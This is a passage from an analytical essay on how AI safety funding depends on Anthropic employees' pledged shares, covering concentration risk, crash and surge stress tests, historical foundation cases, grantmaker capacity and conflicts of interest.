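Keeping the shares paid off almost immediately. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Draws Investor Offers at Over $800 Billion Value* (2026) reported that by April 15, investors were offering to invest at a valuation of about $800 billion or more. Allowing for the new shares Anthropic has issued since, an employee's shares had roughly tripled in value by the listing, so someone who sold $1 million of shares in April gave up a gain of about $2 million.

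However, the employees' bets were not independent. They worked for the same company and could see the same sales growth, so it is not surprising that many made the same decision. Some may have planned to sell after the listing, or been thinking of their own savings rather than charity. Whatever their reasons, the money they had pledged stayed in one company's shares.

### Can a small donor ignore the problem?

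An employee might answer that one person's losses hardly matter to a large cause. Someone who loses half their retirement savings may have to work another ten years, but a donor who provides 0.01% of a field's budget can lose everything without any research group closing. Such a donor should therefore want the highest expected return and pay little attention to risk.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, considered this argument in a 2013 essay. His first reaction was that "an altruist should be risk neutral", because twice as much money does twice as much good when everyone else gives far more. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, argued on similar grounds that altruists should accept more market risk than most people do. He added that riskier shares may in practice have lower average returns, so the extra risk would bring no benefit.

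In *Risk aversion and investment for altruists*, Christiano expected that if the average investor does 10% better, any particular cause will have about 10% more money, regardless of how many donors it has. One donor's returns barely affect that total, but they tend to rise and fall with everyone else's.

The small donor's argument fails for Anthropic shares because being small removes the reason to worry about one's own losses, but not the covariance between one's wealth and the impact per dollar. The donor in the two-world example was already indifferent to risk, because each dollar they gave within a world did the same amount of good, and they still did 30% less good with AI shares.

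The argument is much stronger for risks that other donors do not share. *Against much financial risk tolerance*, an essay on how philanthropists should invest, applies it to donors who are small relative to their cause and to investments with a lot of company-specific risk, such as start-ups. Dickens makes a similar exception for owners of an asset that few other altruists can hold, such as shares in a small private company, as long as it does not make up too much of altruists' total assets. An early Anthropic employee might have qualified for this exception in 2021, but today thousands of colleagues, the co-founders and several of the largest safety donors have the same exposure.

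Suppose 2,500 Anthropic employees had pledged equal amounts. Each would control 0.04% of the total and could correctly say that selling their own shares would make almost no difference. But if all of them kept their shares for that reason and the price halved, the pledges and matching shares, worth $66 billion at the listing price, would lose about $33 billion.

Employees could avoid this without an agreement if each looked at what the others own and adjusted their own holdings. The first to diversify would do the most good, because their money would be available when almost nobody else had any. As more followed, the advantage of diversifying would shrink, and at some point the remaining employees could reasonably keep their shares. So the small donor's argument holds for a minority in a field that has mostly diversified, whereas the field today mostly has not.

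Employees could still have good reason to hold if they expect Anthropic to do much better than the market. In the reversed example, AI shares would have to end up 43% higher in both worlds to match the market portfolio, which is an extra return of more than 7% a year for five years. Many employees may have expected at least that much in April, and they were right. At that time the price came from a private funding round, and staff could see growth that most investors could not. It is harder to be confident of such a return now, because anyone can read the company's accounts and bid for its shares.

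Donors' decisions to sell can also be correlated. The employees' pledged and matching shares come to about 800 million, compared with the 1.127 billion that traded freely after the listing. If most of their owners decided to diversify in the same week of May 2027, they would push the price down before many had sold.

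## What happens to safety budgets if AI valuations collapse?

A sharp fall in AI company shares would affect safety groups' payrolls gradually, probably over a year or two, through a series of decisions by donors and grantmakers. At each stage, they could reduce the loss or add to it.

### From the share price to the payroll

Pledges lose value first, because Anthropic employees have pledged a number of shares rather than a fixed sum. Their tax benefit falls in proportion, because US donors who give long-held shares to a public charity can generally deduct the shares' value on the day of the gift.

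The employee's own savings shrink at the same time. They may have planned to use the shares they meant to keep for a house or retirement, and a company in trouble may start laying off staff. Someone who felt rich enough to give away half their shares may now want to wait. If the shares are already in a donor-advised fund, the donor can't take them back, but can recommend grants more slowly.

Many donors would also be reluctant to sell after a fall. Terrance Odean, a finance researcher, studied 10,000 accounts at a US discount broker and found that investors were about one and a half times as likely to sell a share that had gained value as one that had lost it. Most Anthropic employees received their shares as pay, long before the listing, so few of them would make a real loss. But someone who remembers a price of $120 may feel that selling at $60 is a loss. They may hold on, hoping for a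 recovery, and charities would receive nothing in the meantime.

Professional grantmakers usually respond by cutting new commitments, since they have already promised money to existing grantees. Suppose a funder spends $30 million a year through three-year grants, with $20 million going to grants from the previous two years and $10 million to grants that start this year, most of them renewals. If it has to cut spending to $21 million and keeps its promises, only $1 million is left for the grants that start this year. Cutting the funder's total spending by 30% therefore cuts funding for groups due for renewal this year by 90%.

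Payrolls shrink last because a group that sees the cut coming can leave vacancies open and spend its reserves for some months before it has to dismiss anyone. So a safety group with a grant that runs until 2029 is much less exposed to a crash in 2027 than one whose grant ends that summer, even if both depend on the same donor.

### The collapse of FTX

The fastest loss of safety funding so far came when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022. Its charitable arm, the Future Fund, had launched that February, planning to give at least $100 million that year for work on humanity's long-term future, including AI safety. By September it had committed about $160 million. The fund's staff resigned the day before the bankruptcy, warning that it would probably be unable to honor many of its grants.

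Some grantees also risked having to return money they had already received, because a bankrupt company's estate can try to recover payments the company made before it failed. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI behave as intended, said it would return a $1.25 million grant. Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several effective altruist projects, agreed to pay back about $27 million, the full amount it had received from FTX in 2022. FTX's estate also went to court for information about $6.5 million it had traced to the Center for AI Safety.

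Other funders could not easily fill the gap. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) paused most new commitments in its programs on long-term risks while it decided how much to raise its standard for grants. Applicants had lost one of the field's two largest funders and, for a while, could get little new money from the other.

FTX also owned a stake in Anthropic, for which the exchange and its sister trading firm had paid $500 million. At the start of 2024, the stake was still almost 8% of the company. The estate sold the shares in two stages that year for about $1.3 billion, which went toward repaying FTX's customers and other creditors. Later funding rounds would have diluted the stake, but even at 4% it would have been worth about $56 billion at the listing price.

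The field therefore lost a possible source of funding because the owner of a stake in a very successful company could not pay its debts. The same could happen on a smaller scale to an Anthropic employee who borrows against their shares. If the price fell far enough, the lender could demand more collateral or sell the shares. An employee whose shares were sold would have none left to donate if the price later recovered.

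In other respects, FTX is a poor guide to a fall in AI shares. Its failure involved fraud, but a charity can normally keep a grant from a donor who was honest and solvent when giving it, even if the donor later becomes poor. FTX also lost almost all its value in about a week, while shares that have fallen by 80% can still pay for some research.

### Three funders whose main company fell

Meta's shares lost more than three-quarters of their value between September 2021 and November 2022. Those shares were the main source of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's fortune, and therefore of Open Philanthropy's money. In late 2021, Open Philanthropy tentatively planned to give $500 million to GiveWell's recommended charities in 2022. It later reduced this to $350 million, citing the fall in its donors' assets, and raised the standard for its global health grants.

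Open Philanthropy's allocation of $350 million was 30% less than the $500 million it had planned, but still more than the $300 million it had allocated in 2021. Its total grants were more than $650 million in 2022 and more than $750 million in 2023. It had been spending a small part of its assets each year and was trying to grow, so it could absorb most of the fall by growing more slowly. Charities that had budgeted for the full $500 million would still have noticed a cut.

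Meta's shares nearly tripled in 2023, but Open Philanthropy did not return to its old plan. Late that year, it planned to give GiveWell's charities only about $100 million a year for the next three years. It had by then found other programs that it considered a better use of the money. A grantee that loses funding in a crash cannot count on getting it back when the shares recover, because the funder's priorities may have changed.

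The David and Lucile Packard Foundation had a harder time. Its money came from Hewlett-Packard, whose shares fell by more than 80% from their peak in 2000 to their low in 2002. The foundation still owned about a tenth of the company when shareholders voted on a merger with Compaq in March 2002. Its assets fell from a peak of about $13 billion to less than $5 billion, and its yearly grants fell from well over $400 million to about $200 million. It also laid off many of its staff.

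The Packard Foundation cut its grants by about half while its assets fell by more than 60%, so it partly protected its grantees. But the fall lasted more than two years, longer than most funders can wait. Meta's shares had passed their old peak by early 2024, whereas someone who bought Hewlett-Packard shares at their peak in 2000 was still losing money a decade later. Open Philanthropy's experience shows what a funder can do if the price recovers quickly, but AI donors can't know in advance whether their shares will.

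The Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark is the largest recent case. Through a holding company, it owns about 28% of Novo Nordisk, which makes the weight-loss drug Wegovy. The shares peaked in June 2024 and had lost about two-thirds of their value by the end of 2025. In 2024, however, the foundation awarded about 10 billion kroner (roughly $1.5 billion) in grants, more than in any earlier year.

It could do this because its income comes mainly from dividends and a separate investment portfolio, so it does not need to sell its Novo Nordisk shares. Novo Nordisk raised its dividend for 2024 by about a fifth even as its share price was falling. If the company's profits stay low, the foundation's income will eventually fall too. AI safety donors lack this protection. Companies like Anthropic spend their cash on computing and growth instead of paying dividends, so donors have to sell or give away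 shares at the current price.

### Do funders spend their reserves after a loss?

In principle, a fund with large assets can keep its grants steady through a bad year and make up the difference later. Universities say this is partly what their endowments are for. A typical policy is to pay out 5% of the endowment's average value over the past three years. If an endowment is worth $100 million for two years and then falls 30% to $70 million, the average is $90 million, and the payout in the first year after the loss falls 10%, from $5 million to $4.5 million.

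Brown, Dimmock, Kang and Weisbenner tested whether universities behave like this in *How University Endowments Respond to Financial Market Shocks* (2014), using about two decades of data on US research universities. After losses, many universities paid out less than their own formulas called for, but they did not pay out correspondingly more after gains. This "endowment hoarding" was more common when an endowment was close to its value when the current president took office, which suggests that presidents did not want to be remembered for leaving a smaller one. Losses also led to staff cuts.

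Endowments are meant to last forever, but most Anthropic employees don't have that aim for their giving. A donor who expects advanced AI within ten years has a good reason to spend faster than 5% a year. But the motive in the study, wanting to get a fund back to a value one remembers, would apply just as well to a person with a donor-advised fund, and no law would require that person to give anything in a bad year.

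### A stress test

We can estimate how a crash would affect the safety budget from Anthropic's charitable commitments, excluding the founders' revocable pledge. Canelakes values these commitments at about $144 billion at the November 23 closing price of $87.64, with about $74 billion in the Public Benefit Fund and about $70 billion in employees' pledges and the equity match.

The calculation below assumes that 5% of the $144 billion goes to AI safety, that donors spend this money evenly over 20 years, and that the shares stay at the new price. Nobody has promised the 5%. If the Public Benefit Fund gave nothing to safety, employees would have to direct a little over 10% of their part to safety to reach the same amount.

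The existing safety budget is about $300 million a year. Roughly $180 million of that comes mainly from the fortunes of Moskovitz and Tuna and of Jaan Tallinn. The calculation assumes that these funders would cut their grants by 30% if AI shares halved, as in Open Philanthropy's revised plan for 2022, and by 50% if the shares fell by 80%, as at Packard. It also assumes that the other $120 million would stay the same.

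| | Price of $87.64 | Fall of 50% | Fall of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share price | $87.64 | $43.82 | $17.53 |
| Anthropic commitments, without the founders' pledge | $144 billion | $72 billion | $29 billion |
| Part for AI safety, at 5% | $7.2 billion | $3.6 billion | $1.4 billion |
| Yearly spending from that part | $360 million | $180 million | $72 million |
| Yearly spending from existing funders | $300 million | $246 million | $210 million |
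| Safety budget | $660 million | $426 million | $282 million |
| Change in the safety budget | | −35% | −57% |

The budget falls by less than the shares because some of the money does not depend on AI companies and existing funders can spend a larger part of what they have left. Anthropic's donors could do the same. If the share price halved and they kept giving $360 million a year, their remaining $3.6 billion would last 10 years instead of 20. If the price fell by 80% instead, their money would last four years. Someone who thinks the next few years will decide how AI turns out might happily accept the shorter period.

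The $282 million in the worst case is close to what the field spends now, so the damage from a crash would depend on when it came. If AI shares fell by 80% before the employees' lock-up ends, safety groups would lose money from existing funders and miss out on growth they had hoped for, but they would not yet have hired anyone with the new money. If the same crash came in 2029, after groups had grown to fit a budget of $660 million, the field would have to cut more than half of its spending. Many of the people laid off would have held their jobs for less than two years.

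A larger commitment to safety makes the budget more sensitive to the share price. If 20% of the $144 billion went to safety, the budget would start at $1.74 billion and fall by 71% in the worst case, close to the fall in the shares. At 1%, the budget would start at $372 million and fall by 40%, with most of the loss coming from the existing funders. Faster spending has the same effect as a larger commitment. Spending 5% of the money over five years would come to $1.44 billion a year, the same as spending 20% over 20 years.

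### The swings of 2026

Falls of this size are plausible for AI companies. In July 2026, semiconductor and AI hardware companies lost more than $1 trillion of market value. Bomey (2026) reported in *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* that Nvidia's shares fell by 47.5% between October 6 and November 20, a loss of more than $2.5 trillion. The Nasdaq Composite, an index of the exchange's shares, fell by 17.9%.

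Anthropic went public in the middle of this. Its shares opened at $111.50 on November 19, reached $115.10 that day, and closed at $88.91 the next. Faridi recorded a price of $75.61 during trading on November 24, and the shares fell slightly further the following day. By then, the company had lost about $500 billion in market value since its first trade, according to 快科技's *Anthropic上演大反转* (2026), a Chinese technology report. Anthropic then regained all of that value within six trading days.

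Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026) described investors as split between looking for bargains and worrying about the cost of AI. Even after that day's gains, the Nasdaq was heading for its worst November since 2008. Anthropic's shares recovered much more than the market. MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026) gives a closing price of $121.04 on December 3, nearly 50% above the lowest close. Funds that track the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies on the exchange, will have to buy the shares when Anthropic joins the index on December 21.

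On December 4, AI shares fell again. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue had stayed at about $50 billion for two months, nearly 20% below its target. Nvidia fell by 7.8%, but Anthropic ended the day 4% higher, at about $126. *Nvidia, OpenAI earnings revelations send tech stocks lower* (Deutscher, 2026) suggested that investors may have seen OpenAI's trouble raising money as good for Anthropic.

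The $144 billion in the stress test would have been about $189 billion at the first-day high, $121 billion at the November 25 low and $207 billion at the December 4 close, all within 11 trading days. These swings should hardly change a safety group's plans, since most of the donors could not have sold at any of these prices. From $126, the price would have to fall 65% to reach the $43.82 in the stress test's middle column, and 86% to reach the $17.53 in the last.

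Anthropic and Nvidia moved in opposite directions on some days, which shows that a setback at one AI company need not reduce every donor's wealth. But the July and November falls were broader, and a long bust would probably look more like them. OpenAI's weak sales could also hurt the OpenAI Foundation. According to Deutscher, OpenAI is believed to have lowered the valuation it is seeking from investors to $1.25 trillion.

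### Todd's warning

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, warned in 2024 that a crash in AI shares could leave safety groups short of money. Many of their donors owned such shares, and a crash would probably come when other shares and cryptocurrencies were also falling, so donors' capital might halve. Todd expected the shortage to be milder than the one in 2023, after FTX collapsed, and advised safety organizations to plan for it.

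Todd used option prices to put the chance of Nvidia's shares halving within a year at about 15%. Options are contracts that let investors bet on or insure against changes in a share price. A reader who looked at the same market differently got about 5%. The shares did not halve in the following year, but in the autumn of 2026 they nearly halved in under seven weeks.

Todd was at least as worried about public opinion. After a crash, those who had warned about AI might look like alarmists who had fallen for a bubble, and lawmakers might lose interest for several years. Funding cuts and bad publicity would lower morale, which could lead to public quarrels and more bad publicity. Todd acknowledged that donors could not prevent this by selling their AI shares. A safety group that depends on public attention could therefore have trouble in a crash even if its funders had no exposure.

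Todd partly accepted a reply to the financial part of the warning. If AI shares fall because AI is advancing more slowly, researchers have more time, so losing some money matters less. Todd guessed that a 50% fall might add a couple of years to his estimate of when transformative AI would arrive. Suppose the expected wait grows from six years to eight. In the stress test, the original budget of $660 million a year would have provided about $4 billion over six years, and the reduced budget of $426 million a year would provide $3.4 billion over eight. The total falls by 14%, compared with a 35% cut in the yearly budget.

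A fall in share prices does not necessarily mean that AI progress is slowing, and a donor who assumed so in 2022 would have been badly wrong. Nvidia's shares fell by about two-thirds between November 2021 and October 2022, mainly because interest rates were rising and demand for its graphics cards was weak. Meta's shares reached their low in early November, and FTX failed a week later. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30. Safety funding was at its tightest just as public interest in AI and the race between companies to build it took off. This is the only large fall in donors' wealth that the field has gone through so far, and one episode cannot establish how share prices and AI progress usually move together.

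Even if a crash slows AI progress and makes safety work less urgent, that work can be just as useful. One reader of Todd's essay argued that people who are very pessimistic about AI should plan for scenarios where a crash gives them more time, because those are the only ones where they have a chance of success. On that view, donors need money most after a crash and should hold assets that do well in one, which is the reverse of the usual case for mission hedging with AI shares.

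Another reply is that researchers would be cheaper to hire, because AI companies pay their staff partly in shares and a crash would reduce what they offer. A researcher who receives $300,000 in salary and $700,000 in shares each year, and who could earn $200,000 at a nonprofit, would give up $800,000 a year by moving. If the shares fell by 80%, their pay at the company would drop to $440,000 and they would give up $240,000 by moving. Some people who already wanted to do independent safety work would decide they could afford to.

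If valuations fall, companies can grant more shares to the people they most want to keep, so the best researchers might not become much cheaper to hire. More layoffs would still make hiring easier in general, and computing would probably cost less. But a safety group can benefit only if its funder has money to spend. On November 9, 2022, Meta announced it would lay off 11,000 people, about 13% of its staff. FTX filed for bankruptcy two days later, and that month Open Philanthropy paused most of its new commitments on long-term risks.

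## What happens to safety budgets if AI valuations surge?

A surge in AI company shares would make safety donors richer within days, but years could pass before that wealth funds more safety work. Anthropic's employees cannot sell most of their shares until spring 2027. After that, they still have to decide to give, grantmakers have to find projects worth funding, and the projects have to hire people whom AI companies also want.

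Suppose Anthropic's shares doubled from the $87.64 in the stress test to about $175. The employees' pledges and matching shares would double to $140 billion. The Public Benefit Fund could nearly triple, from $74 billion to about $208 billion, because Anthropic's board can add shares to it as the company grows. If 5% of the total still went to AI safety over 20 years, yearly safety spending from these shares would rise from $360 million to about $870 million.

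### How the Public Benefit Fund grows

Anthropic says the board may add 2% of the company's shares to the fund for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. The baseline is reportedly the $83 listing price, and Canelakes notes that this would put the first threshold near $124.50.

At $124.50 a share, 50% above the baseline, the fund's original 5% stake would be worth $105 billion, up from about $70 billion. The extra 2%, another 339 million shares, would be worth $42 billion. If the total number of shares stayed the same, the fund would then hold 7% of the company, worth about $148 billion, or 110% more than its original stake was worth at the baseline.

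Anthropic has not said how it will set the later thresholds. Each could add another 50% of the baseline, or be 50% above the previous threshold.

| Fund's stake | Price, if each step is 50% of the baseline | Value of the fund | Price, if each step is 50% above the last | Value of the fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $83.00 | $70 billion | $83.00 | $70 billion |
| 7% | $124.50 | $148 billion | $124.50 | $148 billion |
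| 9% | $166.00 | $253 billion | $186.75 | $285 billion |
| 11% | $207.50 | $387 billion | $280.13 | $522 billion |

In *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, Olson (2026) valued the fund at $100 billion if Anthropic reached $2 trillion. That valuation of Anthropic is just short of the first threshold, which corresponds to about $2.1 trillion. Anthropic has not said whether a single day's price above the threshold would be enough. The directors would also have to decide that giving up another $42 billion of shares was fair to the other shareholders.

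A brief surge could enlarge the fund permanently. If the board added the shares at $124.50, the price then fell back to $83, and the fund kept everything, it would be worth $98 billion, 40% more than when it started. But Anthropic has not set aside any of this money for AI safety. In a surge, the fastest-growing part of its charitable commitments would be among the least likely to pay for independent safety groups.

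### Reasons to wait

A rising price encourages donors to keep their shares. Employees who declined to sell in April 2026 saw their shares roughly triple in value by November, and many will be tempted to wait for another rise.

US tax rules also encourage some donors to spread out their gifts. Donors who give long-held shares to a public charity can generally deduct no more than 30% of their income in a year and carry any excess forward for five years. An employee who earns $1 million a year and gives $5 million of shares at once could deduct about $1.8 million over six years and would lose the rest of the deduction.

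Donors can also leave money in donor-advised funds. CFi.CN's *AI新贵即将大举慈善 却撞上低效捐赠体系* (2026), a short Chinese news item, reports that these funds hold more than $300 billion in the United States and pay out about a quarter of it each year, partly to other donor-advised funds. The sponsors earn fees on the assets, so they have little reason to hurry donors. If an account keeps its AI shares and they rise by a third each year, it can pay out a quarter of its value annually without shrinking.

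Donors may give faster this time. Soskis told Pollard that AI wealth comes with a sense of "extreme peril" that should make donors act more urgently. Adam Nash, Daffy's chief executive, said people who work in AI are already giving, although his company sells donor-advised funds.

Waiting does more good only if the shares grow faster than the value of a donated dollar falls. Suppose the field spends $1 billion this year and will spend $3 billion two years from now. At a risk aversion of 1, the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to total spending, so a dollar will then do a third as much good and a donor's shares would have to triple to make up for the delay. If there were also a 25% chance that the money would come too late to matter, they would have to quadruple. A general surge in AI shares would also make other donors richer, and their extra giving would offset some of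 the donor's gain.

### Too few grantmakers and projects

In a May 2026 recruitment post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving's AI staff described a shortage of people to give the money away. They expected a new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. With one fewer hire, they warned, that money would usually go unspent for another year.

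One commenter, who sometimes evaluates grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, named five organizations, including METR, that he thought could each use another $10 million, and questioned why Coefficient needed more staff to fund them. The post's author replied that some groups wanted money from other funders, some could use more money but not well enough to meet Coefficient's standard, and others were waiting for someone to review them. Only the last reason clearly points to a shortage of grantmakers. If the next $10 million would do too little good to meet the standard, more staff would help only if they found better projects.

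Finding better projects takes much more time than reading applications. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, another Coefficient recruitment post, says funders receive no promising applications for most of the work they want done. Examples include tools to detect dangerous AI behavior in everyday use and technology to verify international AI treaties. For such work, Coefficient's staff sometimes design the project, look for a founder and persuade that person to take the money.

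The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest for people seeking grants, estimates how much each funder gives to AI safety and how many of its staff work on it. The last column divides expected giving by that number of staff.

| Funder | Giving in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff | Expected giving per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | 70 | $14 million |
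| Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors | $60 million | $350 million | 13 | $27 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | 2 | $125 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit | $30 million | $100 million | 8 | $13 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | 8 | $4 million |
| Lightcone Commons, a new fund | $0 | $20 million | 2 | $10 million |
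| Schmidt Sciences, a research foundation | $10 million | $20 million | 2 | $10 million |

Together, these funders expect to give nearly $1.8 billion in 2026 with 105 staff, or about $17 million per person. At that rate, it would take about 50 more people to give away the $870 million a year from the doubled Anthropic shares.

The table also shows that the stress test's baseline of $300 million a year is too low for 2026 and probably for 2025. The totals overstate yearly spending because some money appears in two rows and many grants last several years. But even if the average grant lasted two and a half years, $1.8 billion of new grants would pay for about $700 million of work a year.

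Money from new donors may be easier to use than these totals suggest. Coefficient Giving said in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that it could usually offer outside donors opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as the last grants it made with Moskovitz and Tuna's money. Some areas are a poor fit for the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, and a group with several funders depends less on any one of them. The first Anthropic employees to fund safety work could therefore do a lot of good even if Coefficient were running short of good projects.

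### When AI companies pay more

A surge also raises the cost of hiring. The researcher in the earlier example, who would give up $800,000 a year by moving from an AI company to a nonprofit, would give up $1.5 million if the company's shares doubled.

If a safety group raises pay for new recruits, it will probably have to raise pay for its existing staff too. Suppose a group employs 20 people at $200,000 each and needs to offer $300,000 to attract ten more. If everyone gets the higher salary, the payroll rises from $4 million to $9 million. Each additional person effectively costs the group $500,000 a year, and it spends 125% more on salaries to get 50% more staff.

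Funders have decided to pay these higher salaries. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, Coefficient Giving tells founders of safety organizations to budget for salaries that can compete for top talent, because it considers talent the most important constraint. Higher pay should bring some people into the field, but part of every increase goes to people who would have done the work anyway.

For some researchers, though, a surge makes the move easier. An employee who has sold $10 million of shares may no longer care much about salary and could leave to start a nonprofit. That is more likely after the lock-up ends, unless the employee is still waiting to receive valuable shares.

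### The Lilly Endowment

The Lilly Endowment in Indianapolis has been through a similar surge. Members of the Lilly family founded it in 1937 with shares in their drug company, Eli Lilly, and it still held about a tenth of the company when demand for diabetes and weight-loss drugs drove up the share price. Its assets grew from about $15 billion at the end of 2018 to more than $60 billion at the end of 2023.

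The endowment's yearly grants also grew, from several hundred million dollars to well over $1 billion, but with a delay. As a private foundation, it must pay out 5% of its assets each year, but the law bases that amount on average assets over a year and allows until the end of the following year to pay. When assets grow by a third each year, grants under this rule lag well behind. The rule still makes the foundation pay out some of its gains, which donor-advised funds and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund are not required to do.

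The Lilly Endowment could also give large sums to existing institutions. In 2024, for example, it gave $100 million each to the National Park Foundation and the United Negro College Fund, which supports historically Black colleges. The college fund planned to put its gift into an endowment for its member colleges, so most of that money will pay for work over many years. AI safety has few institutions of that size, and a donor who expects advanced AI soon would not want them to save the money.

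The endowment's shares paid off only after a long wait. Eli Lilly's shares lost about three-quarters of their value between 2000 and 2009 and did not regain their old peak until 2018. A foundation that supports education and religion in Indiana can wait 18 years, but a safety funder might have to close programs during the years when they matter most.

### How funders prepared in 2026

Some funders started spending more before the new money arrived. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). In August 2026 alone, it committed as much as in all of 2025.

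Its two main reasons were that AI might transform the world within a few years and that other donors might soon bring much more money to the field. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expected AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. This forecast depended on both Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*), but so far only Anthropic has done so.

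Much of Coefficient's new money goes to large grants. It approved $160 million for Resolution, a new research organization led by Geoffrey Irving, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be working against their users. Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, is due to receive $68 million over three years and plans to roughly triple its capacity.

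Coefficient also sped up its decisions. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Twelve days after first talking with Coefficient, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman got $10 million for an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. To find more founders, Coefficient launched a program that uses talent scouts and rewards successful referrals (Coefficient Giving, *Project Tailwind*). Grants range from $200,000 to more than $200 million.

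New grantmakers have also appeared. Lightcone Commons, with initial money from Tallinn, Moskovitz and others, plans four funding rounds a year and a quicker application process than the Survival and Flourishing Fund's. BlueDot Impact, which trains people for AI safety careers, started making small grants in 2026 and expects to give about $4 million this year. Their capacity is useful for early projects but tiny compared with the sums that Anthropic's employees could give.

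Global health may absorb more of the surge than AI safety. Coefficient Giving called its increase from $175 million to $1 billion a "one-off surge" in *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026). Four months later, Reid (2026) announced further funding in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*. This brought the total for 2026 to 2028 to $4.5 billion, an average of $1.5 billion a year, compared with about $1 billion for AI safety in 2026. Coefficient said in July that supporting GiveWell was a relatively easy way to give more quickly, since programs that deliver health care can grow more readily than research or advocacy.

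GiveWell prepared by expanding its research team from 38 people to 79 in two years, according to its *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026). It also lowered its funding bar, the minimum good a grant must do per dollar, from eight times to six times the good done by giving cash to very poor people. GiveWell estimated that the lower bar might allow about $90 million in extra grants in 2026.

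A grant that just meets the new bar does 25% less good per dollar than one that just met the old bar. Coefficient halved its own bar for global health, partly because it expected more money later. These changes are the closest thing to a published measure of how expected wealth lowers impact per dollar. There is no comparable figure for AI safety, but there is no obvious reason why the same effect wouldn't apply.

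Even GiveWell needs time to spend large sums. Coefficient committed $1 billion to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026, but by November 30 it had funded 30 grants worth about $373 million.

Funders can also deliberately commit gains from AI investments to causes other than AI safety. Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) announced that such gains would help pay for mosquito nets. Malaria programs will benefit if those investments do well, even if AI safety has become more urgent.

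### Can late money still be used?

Suppose an Anthropic employee sells shares when the lock-up ends in May 2027 and spends the summer choosing a safety group. The grant arrives in September. The group recruits over the winter, and the new researchers start in early 2028. If their first project takes a year, it produces results in early 2029. This schedule works if transformative AI arrives in 2032, but the money would achieve very little if such AI arrived in 2028.

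Coefficient made a similar point when it explained why it was giving more now. It considers money that organizations receive today more valuable than money that arrives in two years, because they need time to hire and plan. Dickens's compounding model leaves out this delay.

Some late money could still be useful. An established group with experiments ready to run could buy more computing within weeks. If AI systems could do much of the research by then, the group might also pay to use them without hiring many people. But experienced researchers would still have to choose the questions and check the answers, and donors could not assemble such a team in a month. Late money would therefore be worth most to groups that had already grown with early money.

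### What early spending gives up

The most obvious cost of selling early is the forgone gain on the shares. If an Anthropic employee sold shares in April 2026 and donated the money, giving early was better only if each dollar did more than three times as much good as it would have at the listing. That is possible for a grant that helped start a research group, but much less likely for one that added a little to a well-funded budget.

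Faster grantmaking also leaves less time to spot mistakes. One commenter on the grantmaker post argued that Coefficient's grant to OpenAI, made when OpenAI was still a nonprofit research lab, looks terrible in hindsight. More time might not have prevented that grant, but a funder that waits can learn which organizations do good work and which risks turn out to be serious.

Finally, early spending uses up reserves that a funder might need after a crash. Coefficient acknowledged in July that much of the future funding it expected depended on "extremely volatile assets" and might never arrive. It did not name the assets, but Moskovitz and Tuna's early stake in Anthropic is an obvious candidate. A 30% cut to a $1 billion program would remove $300 million a year, more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Macroscopic Ventures, Lightcone Commons and Schmidt Sciences together expect to give in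 2026.

Safety groups have already begun to grow because they expect this money, so a crash in 2027 would hurt them more than the stress test suggested. The large grants of 2026 would delay the harm. Redwood's new funding covers two years and Epoch's covers three, so if AI shares fell in 2027 and stayed low, the harm would come mainly when these groups asked for renewals in 2028 and 2029.

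## Do the holdings change what funders and safety groups are willing to do?

Safety groups that hire staff because they expect gifts from Anthropic's employees have a reason to want Anthropic's shares to do well. But some of their work could lower the share price, such as finding that a new model is dangerous or campaigning for limits on how quickly companies can build more powerful ones. This is a conflict of interest, meaning a stake in a question that someone is supposed to judge on its merits, even if the stake never changes their judgment.

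### Personal wealth and promised wealth

The most familiar conflict of interest comes from a donor's own wealth, because an employee who keeps Anthropic shares gets poorer if the price falls. Shares the employee has promised to charity create a separate conflict, because the employee wants those charities to have the money.

Suppose Congress is considering a rule that would require AI companies to get government approval before training a larger model, and that Anthropic's shares would fall 20% if it passed. The employee in the earlier example who joined in 2022 keeps 50,000 shares and directs 200,000 to charity, including Anthropic's match. The table shows what the rule would cost at the $83 listing price.

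| What the employee does | Personal loss | Loss to charities |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps 50,000 shares | $830,000 | $3.32 million |
| Gives those shares away too | $0 | $4.15 million |
| Gives them away, and the charities sell all the shares before the fall | $0 | $0 |

Giving away the remaining shares transfers the employee's personal loss to the charities, so an employee who cares about those charities still has a reason to oppose the rule until the shares are sold. US law recognizes this kind of interest in government officials, who generally may not take part in decisions that affect the finances of an organization they serve as a director, even if it is a charity.

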